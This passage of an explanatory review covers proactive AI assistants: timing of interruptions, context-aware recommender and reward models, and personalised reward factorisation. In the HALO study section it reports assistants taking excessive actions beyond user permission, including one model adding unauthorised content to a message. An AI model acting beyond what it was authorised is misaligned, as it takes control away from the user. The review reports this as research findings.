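The models could usually recognise a suitable point to send a message when they could see the whole chat. When they had to decide during a live chat, they sent 46.4% of messages before any participant's acceptable range had begun, and only 1.0% after every range had ended.

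Part of this imbalance arises because a model that wrongly waits can still send the message at the next turn, but one that wrongly sends it can't take it back. If a model makes that second mistake at only 2.5% of turns and the acceptable range begins after 25 turns, the chance of sending the message too early is 1 − 0.975²⁵, or about 47%. A real assistant that checks every few seconds whether to speak likewise needs a very low error rate per check.

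The comparison with people supports this explanation, because people also sent 39.7% of messages too early. The comparison is weaker evidence that people have better timing than models, because the margin of error on the 23.7% is about five or six percentage points, roughly the gap between people and the average model. That margin holds for either number of human placements that Wang and colleagues give, 192 in the main text and 331 in an appendix. The best configuration, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash with extended reasoning, reached 32.8%.

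The models' written reasoning suggests another cause. Wang and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons in 4,349 cases where a model's reasoning was available. In 92.8% of them, the only reason the model gave for sending the message was its relevance to the current turn. In another 7.0%, the model argued that the moment was appropriate, and in 0.14%, or about six cases, it explicitly considered waiting. In terms of the interruption rule, the models mostly considered whether the message would be useful, and hardly ever whether a later moment would be better. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined a model's choice, and the models were asked only whether to send the message now. Asking them to compare now with later moments might produce different results.

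Participants agreed much more about acceptable moments than about the best one. For 77% of messages, at least one point fell within everyone's acceptable range, but everyone chose the same best point for only 30%. They tended to agree when a message had an obvious place, as when it answered someone who had just asked about a bus fare. But a suggestion about snacks could fit either when food first came up or when the group returned to it much later. Participants could revise their choices after seeing others' choices, which raised agreement on the best point from 31.3% to 40.6%. Some of the final agreement may therefore reflect people adjusting to one another.

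In PITCH, several people judged the same message at every point in the same conversation, giving crossed data that chat logs lack. When everyone shares an acceptable range, a message outside it is badly timed for the whole group, so a system can apply what it learns to all of them. For the other 23% of messages, no point suited everyone, so a system would also have to learn each person's timing preferences.

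The judgements have a weakness as a measure of interruption. Participants made them afterwards, with the full transcript in front of them, so nobody lost their train of thought. A message sent during the conversation might also have changed the rest of it.

### Too early, or too much

Assistants that can act in a user's apps may also do too much. In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios around 50 fictional people with simulated email, calendars, chats and wallets. At a given point in a scenario, a model could look up records and then do nothing, alert the user, prepare something such as a draft, or take an action such as making a payment. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from 10 models. When they rejected an intervention, they recorded separately whether it came too early or too late and whether it did too little or too much.

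Annotators rejected 3,575 responses, and 61.2% were premature, excessive or both. "Excessive" means going beyond what the evidence or the user's permission supports, so this figure covers more than bad timing. The error rates for each model imply that about 49% of the rejected responses were premature and 33% excessive, with some counted as both. About 17% came too late.

Intervening less often doesn't always improve responses. At 623 points where Pei and colleagues could compare two Gemini models, the one that intervened more often (by 29 percentage points) had a share of acceptable responses 15 percentage points lower. At 201 points where they compared two Qwen models, the one that intervened more often (by 27 percentage points) had a share 14 percentage points higher. The larger Qwen model was also newer, so its interventions may simply have been better.

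HALO separates timing from extent, but it can't separate timing from personal taste because each response has only one annotator. Suppose an assistant reminds someone on Monday to buy a present for Saturday, and the annotator calls this premature. Monday may be too early for almost anyone, or the annotator may always shop at the last minute. A second annotator's verdict on the same reminder would help tell these apart, and so would the first annotator's verdict on the same reminder sent on Thursday.

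The same annotator judged every model's responses to a given scenario, which makes the comparison between models fairer but ties the labels for each scenario to one person's tastes. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that borderline responses may be useful to some people and intrusive to others, and that their annotators had broadly similar backgrounds. The annotators were also judging on behalf of fictional people, so the labels reflect how an interruption looks to an observer.

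Annotators often rejected interventions whose timing they considered appropriate (991 cases). In this group, 53% of the 623 alerts gave too little help and 76% of the 312 completed actions went too far. In one scenario, the user had authorised a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". A Qwen model sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 also found this restriction but added a name, a location and a request, which the annotator judged excessive.

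For 70% of the well-timed alerts that gave too little help, another model had produced an acceptable alert at the same point in the same scenario. These cases are easier to interpret because the annotator and the moment were the same, so the content must have made the difference. If a system learned from these rejections to send alerts at another time, its alerts would still give too little help and would no longer be well timed.

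### How an assistant learns never to offer

The opposite mistake is to blame the content when the timing was bad. Suppose an assistant estimates the probability that a user wants dinner suggestions as (acceptances + 1) / (offers + 2), which gives 0.5 before any offers. It assumes that every interruption has a penalty of 1, so it makes suggestions as long as the estimate is above 0.125.

The assistant happens to make its first six suggestions during meetings, and the user dismisses them all. The estimate falls to 1/8, or 0.125, and the assistant stops making suggestions. She would have welcomed half of them in the evenings, for an average value of 3 each, but the assistant gets no new feedback, so the estimate never changes. In the earlier alert example, feedback kept arriving but gave a misleading average, whereas here the assistant cuts off the feedback that could correct its estimate.

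Separate estimates for meetings and evenings would prevent this. Six dismissals during meetings would lower the meeting estimate to 0.125 and leave the evening estimate at 0.5, so the assistant would keep offering suggestions after work. However, the assistant would have to detect when the user was in a meeting to apply the dismissals to the right estimate.

If the company also pools the dismissals in a shared reward model, the mistake spreads to other users.

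### What being ignored means

Users often neither accept nor dismiss an offer. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied 18 people programming with an AI assistant. Each participant used three versions, one that mostly waited for requests and two that also stepped in unasked. The researchers recorded 398 unrequested interventions.

| What the participant did | Interventions | Share |
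|---|---|---|
| Engaged with it, for example by replying or using the code | 212 | 53.3% |
| Turned to it, found it unhelpful and interruptive, and dismissed or undid it | 48 | 12.1% |
| Ignored it or did not notice it | 138 | 34.7% |

The assistant's measured success rate depends heavily on how a company treats the ignored interventions in the last row. Counting them as failures gives a rate of 53%, while leaving them out gives 82% (212 of 260 cases). Neither figure is clearly right, because some participants may have seen the offer and rejected it, while others may have been too busy to look or may never have noticed it.

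The disruptions don't isolate the effect of timing either. Pu and colleagues counted an intervention as disruptive only if the participant found it both unhelpful and interruptive, so bad content and bad timing could both contribute. A useful suggestion that broke someone's concentration would not have counted.

Participants ignored about half of the assistant's interventions that followed a completed block of code. The cause may be bad timing, but it may also be dull content, since many of these messages merely acknowledged the code and asked whether the user needed more help. Participants engaged more often after they had run the program (66.7%) or changed several lines at once (73.1%).

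The assistant also stepped in when users had been inactive for a while, on the assumption that they had attention to spare, but participants said they were often thinking hard at those moments. Three participants welcomed unprompted feedback after an error, while two opposed it because they feared it would introduce more errors and make debugging harder. The lesson from a complaint about such feedback would therefore apply to one person in one kind of situation, which the c(u, t, y) term in the satisfaction formula represents.

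A study of writers shows more clearly what ignoring an offer can mean. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave 16 employees of a large software company a text editor with AI "partners" that offered ideas as they wrote. Each offer first appeared as a small tag beside the text, which the writer had to click to read the suggestion. Over a week, participants ignored 641 of 1,100 offers (58%).

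Participants had not read the suggestions behind those tags, so ignoring a tag could not reflect what they thought of the suggestion's content. They explained that they often kept typing because they already knew what to write next. Although they ignored most of the help, they rated it on average 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and 7.9 for timeliness. A company that treated every ignored tag as a complaint would conclude that these fairly satisfied users disliked the product.

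Participants ignored 64% of offers that followed a pause in typing, but only 35% of those that followed a text selection. A pause can mean that a writer is stuck or concentrating, and the software detects only the pause. Selecting a passage is a stronger sign that she wants to do something with it.

An assistant can treat silence as a reason to wait without treating it as dislike. *ComPeer* (2024) describes a chat companion for students under stress that sometimes starts conversations. It scores the importance of each planned message from 0 to 1 and uses the score as the probability of sending it, so an exam failure is more likely to prompt a message than dinner with friends. If the student doesn't reply, the companion sends no other planned messages for a set period (three hours in the study). The silence doesn't lower the importance of the topic, so the companion won't learn to stop asking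 about exams after three unanswered messages, but it won't learn anything about the student's timetable either.

### Learning when to offer help

A system can learn better timing from how users respond. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 32 people answering general-knowledge questions. The system used mouse movements, skin conductance and the known difficulty of the question to estimate how overloaded each participant was. When the estimate rose above a threshold, the system offered an explanation from a language model. The threshold started at 12 and changed after every question.

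| Help offered? | User's response | Answer | Change to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | | Right | +1 |
| No | | Wrong | −4 |
| Yes | Accepted | Right | −1 |
| Yes | Accepted | Wrong | −2 |
| Yes | Declined | Right | +4 |
| Yes | Declined | Wrong | +2 |

A higher threshold means fewer offers. Each participant also answered a set of questions with these changes reversed and another with random changes. The type of help was the same in all three versions.

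| Version | Offers accepted | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Rules as in the table | 67.6% | 62% |
| Random changes | 44.4% | 55% |
| Rules reversed | 38.8% | 51% |

The same people used all three versions, so their general attitude to being helped can't easily explain the differences, and the experiment separates timing from lasting taste better than HALO does. It provides less evidence about the harm of interrupting, since participants were only answering questions. The successful version mainly offered help when people needed it, which corresponds to a higher p in the interruption rule. It also made slightly more offers, about 14 per 20 questions compared with 11 or 12 in the other versions, which may have contributed to its higher scores, although the difference was not statistically significant.

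One weakness of the rules is that a declined offer raises the threshold for every later question. In interviews, 27 of the 32 participants said that whether they accepted help depended on how confident they were of the answer. Someone may decline help with a geography question because she knows the capital of Peru. That doesn't show whether she needs help with the chemistry question that follows, but if she answers the geography question correctly, the threshold rises by 4, and the system may miss the moment when she does need help.

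This system can recover because it doesn't rely only on users' reactions. If it stays silent and the participant gets the answer wrong, the threshold falls by 4. The dinner assistant gets no such signal if it makes no suggestion on an evening when the user would have liked one. Most everyday assistants also have no answer key to show when they should have spoken.

Training on whether people accept an offer may not teach a model why they reject it. Pei and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters on 7,600 of HALO's annotated responses and tested it on the other 400. Its accuracy at predicting whether the annotator would accept a response rose from 48.5% to 56.0%, but its accuracy at predicting the timing label fell from 61.3% to 57.3%. It predicted verdict, timing and extent all correctly for only 22.8% of responses, down from 33.8%. The researchers call these comparisons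 exploratory, and a different training set-up might avoid the decline.

Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained an assistant to treat timing as a separate preference. They used a language model to simulate a week in the lives of 1,000 people, who accepted or rejected an assistant's offers and explained why. The researchers sorted the explanations into five categories, including when to interrupt ("Notify about deliveries after 6pm on weekdays"), how much the assistant may do on its own, and how it should phrase things ("Keep responses brief").

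A small language model learned from about 100,000 such examples to recognise which categories matter in a given situation. It then used simple feedback from each user to adjust how strongly it weighed each category. Such an assistant could respond to the six dismissals during meetings by changing when it makes dinner suggestions, without concluding that the user dislikes them.

The trained assistant made better timing decisions than an untuned model, and in a study with 34 participants, people reported more satisfaction and trust as it adapted to them. Those ratings cover the assistant's tone and initiative as well as its timing, so they don't show how much the timing improved for real users. The simulated users explained every reaction, which real users rarely do. When a real user dismisses a suggestion without explaining why, the assistant still has to infer whether it was wrong, ill-timed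 or unsuitable for that person.

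## Preference models that are told the situation

A preference model can take the user's situation as an input alongside the request and the output, so it can score the same output differently at different times. For example, if a user dismisses a dinner suggestion during a meeting, information about the meeting makes it easier to tell whether the timing or the suggestion was the problem. Researchers call this extra input "context", but they use the word for several different things.

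### Three meanings of context

Context can mean the circumstances in which someone judges an output, such as place, activity, mood or time. The same cook may prefer a two-hour lasagne to a ten-minute omelette on a Sunday but prefer the omelette on a Tuesday after work, when there is less time to cook.

The situation can also mean the purpose of the output, or the criterion for judging it. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student who requests an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The student will prefer a version about vitamin C and the topping's history if the essay is for a nutrition class, but a version about sales if it is for a business competition.

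Finally, context can mean the other options on display. Li and Zhao (2023), in *Pacos*, asked 647 people to choose a seller of a weighing scale from lists of four, based on price and reputation. Sellers 3 and 4 appeared in two lists, with rivals picked to make a different seller stand out in each. In one list, 45% of people chose seller 3 and 40% chose seller 4. In the other, 25% chose seller 3 and 53% chose seller 4. The percentages alone don't prove that anyone switched from 3 to 4, because seller 4 could have gained people who had first chosen neither. However, Li and Zhao also examined a participant whose preference did reverse.

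A model that scores each option separately can't reproduce this result. The standard model for longer lists, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula, is:

P(option i) = e^(U(i)) / (sum of e^(U(k)) over every option k on the list)

The ratio of seller 3's share to seller 4's is then e^(U(3) − U(4)), whatever else is on the list. But the observed ratio was 1.13 in one list and 0.47 in the other. In Li and Zhao's model, Pacos, the score depends on the whole list. It is the sum of three parts: the seller's price and reputation, with weights that vary with the list; a comparison with each rival; and the seller's position on the page.

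The researchers trained Pacos on seven lists that had produced no reversals and tested it on two pairs of lists that had. A neural-network version predicted both reversals, a simpler version predicted one, and the standard model predicted neither. Because the researchers designed the test lists to cause reversals, the experiment can't show how common they are. But it gives companies a reason to record which alternatives a user saw, since someone may reject a recipe only because of what appeared beside it.

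### Ratings that depend on context

An ordinary recommender system predicts a rating from a user and an item. A context-aware one, the subject of an overview by Adomavicius, Mobasher and colleagues (2011), *Context-Aware Recommender Systems*, adds a third input:

Users × Items × Contexts → Ratings

If the cook rates lasagne 9 on Sundays and 3 on Tuesdays, a system that isn't told the day may settle on 6, which is wrong on both days. *Comparing Context-Aware Recommender Systems in Terms of Accuracy and Diversity*, by Panniello, Tuzhilin and Gorgoglione, tests the three standard ways of using this kind of extra input.

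Pre-filtering selects the ratings from the matching context and then applies an ordinary recommendation method to them. For example, a system would use only weekday ratings to recommend a dish for Tuesday. The dinner assistant with separate estimates for meetings and evenings was a simple case.

Post-filtering makes ordinary predictions from all the ratings and adjusts them afterwards. Panniello and colleagues based the adjustment on the share of similar users who had chosen an item in the same context. If two of ten similar cooks had made lasagne on a weekday, the share would be 0.2. One version removes items whose share is below a threshold. Another multiplies the predicted rating by the share, so in this example an 8 becomes 1.6.

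Contextual modelling uses context in the prediction itself. Panniello and colleagues built a separate profile for each user in each context, such as "this cook on weekdays", and looked for similar profiles. The match can come from another context, so one cook's weekday profile may help predict another cook's Sunday preferences.

Sparse data is a problem for all three designs. In one dataset, 556 students simulated purchases on Amazon and stated at the start of each session whether they were shopping for themselves or for a gift. When this purpose was ignored, 52% of the cells in the user-item table were empty. Splitting the data into personal purchases and gifts raised this to 71%, and splitting it into six narrower purposes, such as a gift for a parent, raised it to 84%.

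The table shows precision, the share of recommended items that users went on to choose, averaged over this dataset and one from an electronics shop where the context was the time of year.

| Design | Broad contexts | Narrow contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filtering | 34% | 22% |
| Post-filtering, removing items | 42% | 34% |
| Post-filtering, multiplying ratings | 27% | 16% |
| Contextual modelling (four versions) | 37–48% | 22–28% |

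Pre-filtering does worse because it discards most of the ratings before making a prediction. Removing items after prediction lost the least precision, since the predictions still drew on all the data, but it made the recommendations less varied. It scored 65% out of 100% on a diversity index with narrow contexts, while every other method scored about 95%. Multiplying the ratings was much less reliable. In data from a comics shop, where 98–99% of the cells were empty, its precision was below 6%, compared with over 50% for removing items.

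The best version of contextual modelling was the most precise with broad contexts, but its precision fell by about 20 percentage points with narrow ones. *Interpreting Contextual Effects By Contextual Modeling In Recommender Systems* (2017) argues, however, that contextual modelling eases the sparsity that filtering creates. Its examples are mostly factorisation methods, which learn patterns shared across users and contexts. Panniello and colleagues instead tested methods that search for similar profiles, so both papers could be right about the methods they discuss.

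### Judging text within a context

Language models can take a context described in words, so they don't need a separate table of ratings for every situation. Pitis and colleagues propose two steps: establish the context, either by asking for it or by inferring it, and then judge the outputs within it. They divide the possible error in the same way. Let D(c) be the true difference in value between two outputs in the actual context c, let D̂ be the model's estimate of that difference, and let ĉ be the context the model assumes. Then:

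total error ≤ |D(c) − D̂(c)| + |D̂(c) − D̂(ĉ)|

The first term is the error the model would make even with the correct context. The second is how much its estimate changes because it uses the wrong context.

The earlier alert is worth 10 more than silence when the user has lost track of time and 1 less when she is putting on her coat. If she has lost track of time but the model assumes she is putting on her coat and estimates the difference as −1, its total error is 11. Had it known the situation, it would have estimated 7, so 3 of the error comes from poor judgement and 8 from the wrong context. Better training on alerts could reduce the error to 8, but removing the rest would require better information about the user's situation at that moment.

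When a model assigns probabilities to several contexts, the first term becomes the average judging error across them. The second term multiplies the size of each context's estimated difference by the error in that context's probability, and adds up the results. An error in a context's probability therefore matters more when the estimated difference between the outputs in that context is larger.

The problem remains after the split. Pitis and colleagues point out that if the stated context were "the preferred response is B", judging would be trivial and all the difficulty would lie in finding the context.

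To test the judging step, they used GPT-4 Turbo to write datasets of preference reversals. Each pair has one request, two answers and two contexts, with a different answer preferred in each context, so a model that ignores the context can score only about 50%. In one version the context is a criterion, such as including nutritional facts about pineapple, and in the other it is a scenario, such as a nutrition class, from which the model must infer what matters. The training set has 10,167 pairs and the test set 1,000, with no requests in common. People who checked 100 examples of each version agreed with the intended preference 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

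The researchers also tried a context that should reverse a model's usual judgements. They took people's choices between chatbot answers from the Chatbot Arena collection and told the models to rate poor answers higher. The last column shows how often the models still agreed with the people's choices, so lower is better.

| Model | Told a criterion | Told a scenario | Told to favour poor answers |
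|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, a reward model | 87.6% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% | 64.8% |
| The same model after training on reversals | 98.5% | 96.2% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 92.5% | 81.1% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 39.3% |

UltraRM agreed with people's choices 77% of the time with no instruction and 72% of the time when instructed to reverse its preferences. A complete reversal would have lowered agreement to 23%. Training on reversals helped, but the trained model's agreement stayed near 52%, despite its almost perfect scores on the reversal tests. It was much better at using the kind of context in its training data than at following an unusual instruction.

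On ordinary Chatbot Arena choices, adding a context that GPT-4 had guessed from the request and the two answers raised this model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 had also seen which answer the person chose, the context it wrote raised accuracy to 90.9%. That figure is an upper bound, since such a context can reveal the person's choice, but the gap suggests that finding the right context was a bigger obstacle than judging the answers once the context was known.

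### Whether newer reward models use the context

Later reward models accept a written principle when scoring answers. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RewardAnything* on 1,002 rankings of answers, each with a principle such as favouring concise language. Three ordinary reward models ordered 63–71% of pairs correctly. GPT-4.1 scored 82.5%, and the team's much smaller model, trained to follow principles, scored 81.9%. A version of that model trained and run without principles scored 67.4%.

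*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to judge, yes or no, whether a response satisfies a given principle. It scored 91.6% on 487 comparisons covering qualities such as clarity and lack of repetition. But a Bradley-Terry model that wasn't given the principle scored 89.5%, so most of the comparisons could be judged correctly without it. A version that reasoned before answering scored only 83.8%, perhaps because its earlier training had taught it to focus on correctness.

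Neither test requires the preferred answer to change with the principle, so a high score on either is weaker evidence that a model uses context than a high score on paired reversals. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing reversals in *Using Context Is Not Enough*. They gave reward models examples of a user's past choices, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels so that the examples described someone with the opposite tastes. Only 14% of the models' initially correct predictions changed.

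The models had used the examples in some way. In one case, including them raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%. The researchers suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before. Some predictions should stay the same after the swap, because some answers are wrong for every user, such as baking lasagne at 80 °C. But it is hard to explain 86% that way in data meant to capture personal preferences.

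Their remedy uses each past choice to adjust a small set of the model's weights towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, so swapping the labels reverses the adjustment. The remedy improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best existing methods.

### Dislikes without permanent bans

Online shops often respond to a dislike by blocking similar products. In *ConRec*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this removes too much. If a customer dislikes bulky shoes, blocking all shoes hides slim ones too. Permanent blocking also prevents the shop from learning whether the dislike has passed, just as the dinner assistant never learned that evenings were fine because it had stopped making suggestions.

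Blocking also distorts the data. On Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, only 7% of customers' next dislikes fell in the category they disliked most, partly because the platform had already hidden those products. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a language model to predict a customer's dislikes over the following seven days from their past likes and dislikes. The model's reward rises when its predictions resemble products the customer later dislikes, or products other customers tend to dislike along with those. The reward falls when the predictions resemble products the customer later likes.

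In an earlier type of model, adding customers' history of likes to their history of dislikes cut accuracy in predicting the next dislike by nearly half, because the long list of likes drowned out the dislikes. The team avoided this by starting with three days of dislikes, then adding the remaining dislikes, and finally adding the likes.

When the finished model had to pick the one disliked product out of 20, it was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the best earlier method and 5% for guessing. When it had to name products without a list of options, its 20 predictions included one the customer disliked in the next week in only 4.4% of cases, up from 3.9%.

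These were offline tests on past data, so they don't show whether customers would be happier. The plan is still to filter out products that closely resemble the predicted dislikes. This filter can be narrower than a ban on a category, and new behaviour can change it. But "context" here means the customer's history, not their mood or surroundings, so the model may not distinguish someone who dislikes winter boots from someone who didn't want to see them in July.

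### When the context is missing or private

Some context is hard to observe, and people may not want a company to collect it. But a company already knows which options it displayed, and users can often state their purpose, as when someone says that a recipe is for a vegan friend this evening. Circumstances are the hardest to obtain. Li and Zhao left weather and surroundings out of Pacos because they are not easily observed.

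Asking works when the person is already using the system, as with the students who stated what they were shopping for, but not for the alert, because asking the user whether she has lost track of time would itself interrupt her.

A system can instead infer context from past choices. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label preferences on behalf of five invented users and then guess each user's profile from some of those choices. Without a profile, their trained reward model predicted 52.8% of the preferences correctly. A profile inferred from two choices raised this to 63.7%, and one inferred from 32 choices raised it to 76.2%, close to the 80.3% it reached with the true profile. Real people are probably less consistent than GPT-4 playing a role. The method also suits lasting tastes better than passing circumstances, such as being in a meeting, which will usually end before the user has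 made 32 choices.

Choices alone may also contain too little information. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports that models couldn't adapt to unfamiliar preferences when given only people's choices, but could when also given how long each choice took. A quick choice tends to indicate a strong preference, and a slow one near-indifference. Response times don't show why someone prefers an option, though, and using them requires a company to record more of people's behaviour.

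Privacy and accuracy don't always conflict. A phone could share only that its owner is busy, without revealing who is in the meeting or what it is about. Panniello and colleagues found that every method they tested was more precise with broad contexts than with narrow ones, which suggests that broad categories can even help when data is sparse.

Even uncertain context can improve a decision if the system also accounts for how much is at stake. In the earlier example, the weaker calendar clue implied a 43% chance that the user had lost track of time, and pooled comparisons still favoured silence. A model that values each situation separately would value the alert at 0.43 × 10 − 0.57 × 1, or about 3.7, and send it.

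## Outputs that do not suit a particular person

A vegetarian will reject beef lasagne whatever the day or place, so a reward model needs information about her, rather than about the situation, to predict her reaction. A personalised reward model therefore takes the user as an input along with the request and the output. It has to learn her preferences, often from a handful of reactions, without also treating facts, such as the temperature at which lasagne bakes, as different for her.

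### A shared score and personal weights

A simple design adds a personal part to a score that is the same for everyone:

r(u, y) = s(y) + w₁(u) × f₁(y) + w₂(u) × f₂(y) + …

The shared score is s(y). Each f measures a dimension on which tastes differ, such as formality or length, and each w is the weight this user gives that dimension. The weighted sum replaces a(u, y) in the earlier formula for satisfaction. All users share the same dimensions, so the system has to learn only a few weights for each user.

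Suppose Ana and Ben both ask for a lasagne recipe. A recipe that works has a shared score of 4, and one with the oven at 80 °C has a shared score of 0. Formality is 1 for formal wording and −1 for chatty wording. Ana's weight for formality is 1 and Ben's is −1.

| Recipe | Shared score | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, 180 °C | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatty, 180 °C | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Formal, 80 °C | 0 | 1 | −1 |
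| Chatty, 80 °C | 0 | −1 | 1 |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, Ana chooses the formal working recipe over the chatty one 88% of the time, and Ben does so 12% of the time. Their pooled choices split evenly, so the two recipes would get the same score if Ana and Ben shared a single scoring. But each would choose a working recipe in the wrong tone over a broken one in the right tone 88% of the time.

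To train such a model, a company labels each recorded choice with the person who made it. When Ana picks the formal recipe, the training procedure can raise either that recipe's shared score or Ana's weight for formality. Ben's opposite choice cancels an increase in the shared score but not in Ana's weight, so training stores their disagreement in their individual weights and their agreement about the temperature in the shared score.

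A model can learn the dimensions, so nobody has to choose them in advance. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to learn them from many people's choices, with only a non-identifying label for each person. For a new user, the system keeps the dimensions fixed and fits only the weights. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) describes a method for image generators that splits each weight into a part common to all users and a personal deviation. Adding up the common parts gives a shared score again.

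These weights appear to vary widely from person to person. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 128,317 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where people compare two anonymous answers to their own question. Their model includes each answer's accuracy, as scored by an AI judge, and each user's personal weights for features of style. Tables make an answer slightly more popular on average, but an estimated 42% of users prefer answers without them.

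They then simulated users with these tastes and picked answers for them from ten language models. Answers picked by each user's own tastes beat the best single model's answers 65% of the time, compared with 54% for answers picked by the average user's tastes.

### Variational reward factorisation

A few judgements aren't enough to estimate someone's weights precisely. A user who has picked the formal reply in two comparisons out of three may like formality or may hardly care. A method that stores only a best guess could treat her the same as someone who has picked it in 20 comparisons out of 30.

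Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, keep a distribution instead, meaning a best guess together with a measure of its uncertainty. Their method works in four steps:

1. A language model reads each of the user's past choices, and a small network converts the choice into a position on a map of preferences, with a standard deviation for its uncertainty.
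2. The method combines these positions into one, counting the more certain ones more heavily. A position of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a position of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 combine to 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.45.
3. The map also contains a fixed number of styles shared by all users, each with its own position and spread. The closer the user is to a style, the more weight it gets, and the weights add up to 1.
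4. Each style has its own scoring function, and the user's score for an output is the weighted sum of the styles' scores.

On a one-dimensional map, the distance in step 3 is the squared difference in position plus the squared difference in spread. Each style's weight is proportional to e^(−distance / τ), where τ controls how strongly the nearest styles dominate. In this example, τ is 1, and two users have the same best-guess position but different amounts of uncertainty.

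| User | Formal style (position 1, spread 0.2) | Mixed style (position 0, spread 1) | Chatty style (position −1, spread 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0.8, spread 0.3 | 72% | 25% | 3% |
| Position 0.8, spread 1 | 48% | 50% | 2% |

The system has less information about the second user, so it relies less on her apparent taste for formality. The two users get different weights only because the three styles differ in spread.

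The method also makes its predictions more cautious when the styles disagree. If m is the weighted average of the styles' score differences between two outputs and v is their weighted variance, the predicted probability of choosing the first output is:

σ(m / √(1 + πv / 8))

Suppose a formal recipe scores 2 points above a chatty one under the formal style, 2 points below it under the chatty style, and the same under the mixed style. The formula predicts that the first user will choose the formal recipe 76% of the time and the second user 68% of the time. If a working recipe scores 4 points above one at 80 °C under all three styles, v is 0 and the formula predicts that both users will choose the working recipe 98% of the time. Uncertainty about a user's taste therefore doesn't weaken a prediction when the score difference is the same under every style. But the training doesn't require errors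 to score alike under every style, so they will do so only if the users' choices lead to that.

Lee and colleagues compared their method with a Bradley-Terry model that ignores the user and with four earlier personalised methods, the oldest from 2024. Their method was the most accurate on all three datasets. The table shows how often it and the Bradley-Terry model predicted users' choices correctly.

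| Dataset | Shared model | Variational reward factorisation |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated users), very diverse tastes | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| PersonalLLM, nearly uniform tastes | 94.7% | 96.6% |
| TL;DR (summaries), 150 training choices per user | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| PRISM (real people's conversations) | 60.1% | 61.8% |

The gain was largest for simulated users with very diverse tastes. For real people, it was about two percentage points, and accuracy stayed much closer to the 50% expected from guessing. The predicted probabilities improved more than accuracy did. On PRISM, the average gap between them and the actual outcomes fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

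Personalisation can also reduce accuracy. On the very diverse version of PersonalLLM, all four earlier methods were less accurate overall than the non-personalised model. One of them, PReF, was right 94.4% of the time for users in its training data but only 81.1% for new ones.

The combining rule in step 2 can misrepresent people whose tastes depend on the situation. Suppose one choice puts a user at 1 and another puts her at −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The rule places her at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.35, as if both choices had put her at 0. Someone who wants formal replies at work and chatty ones at home could look like someone who consistently wants a mixture. Lee and colleagues show a user with varied choices who got a wider spread than one with consistent choices, but under this rule the extra width must come from the uncertainty of the individual choices. They leave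 adapting to different requests and to changing tastes for future work.

### A test of taste alone

A reward model can predict many of Ana's choices without knowing anything about her, because she usually rejects recipes that don't work. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model recognises personal fit, using pairs of answers meant to differ only in that respect.

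The team took 2,830 questions, each from a different user, about arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society. The questions came from an existing collection that also lists what each user wanted the answer to cover. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a "chosen" answer that followed this list and a "rejected" one written to avoid it. Five annotators scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the team rewrote the problem cases in two rounds, 156 pairs in the first and 26 in the second. The table gives the range of average scores across the three subjects.

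| Quality | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Fit with the user's criteria | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

Personal fit is by far the largest difference, but the rejected answers are also slightly worse in every other respect. A model that judged only general quality could therefore do better than chance.

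The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the chosen answer 72.4% of the time for arts, 75.9% for lifestyle and 75.5% for society. In this main test, the models received no information about the user, so their success had to come from general quality and from what Ma and colleagues describe as an overlap between personal criteria and common sense. For example, one user's criteria included communicating with a supervisor, which most people would consider sensible workplace advice.

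Gemini was right 98–99% of the time when it received the user's actual criteria. The hard part is inferring those criteria, as with the inferred contexts in the previous section. Adding the user's past posts to the input made standard reward models less accurate. Using a separate model to first turn those posts into a list of likely criteria restored the accuracy and often raised it above the original level.

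Ma and colleagues also trained personalised reward models and gave them a user profile. None exceeded 70.5% in any subject, which is below Gemini's scores without a profile. But each user appears only once, so the benchmark can't measure how well a model learns someone's weights from repeated judgements.

### Rewarding correctness and preference separately

An assistant that plans trips or makes purchases can do the task badly, and it can also misjudge what the user wants. *From Correctness to Preference* describes a training framework that gives such assistants one reward for the quality of the work and another for how well it suits the user. In the paper's example, one user wants museums on a one-day trip to Tokyo and another wants anime.

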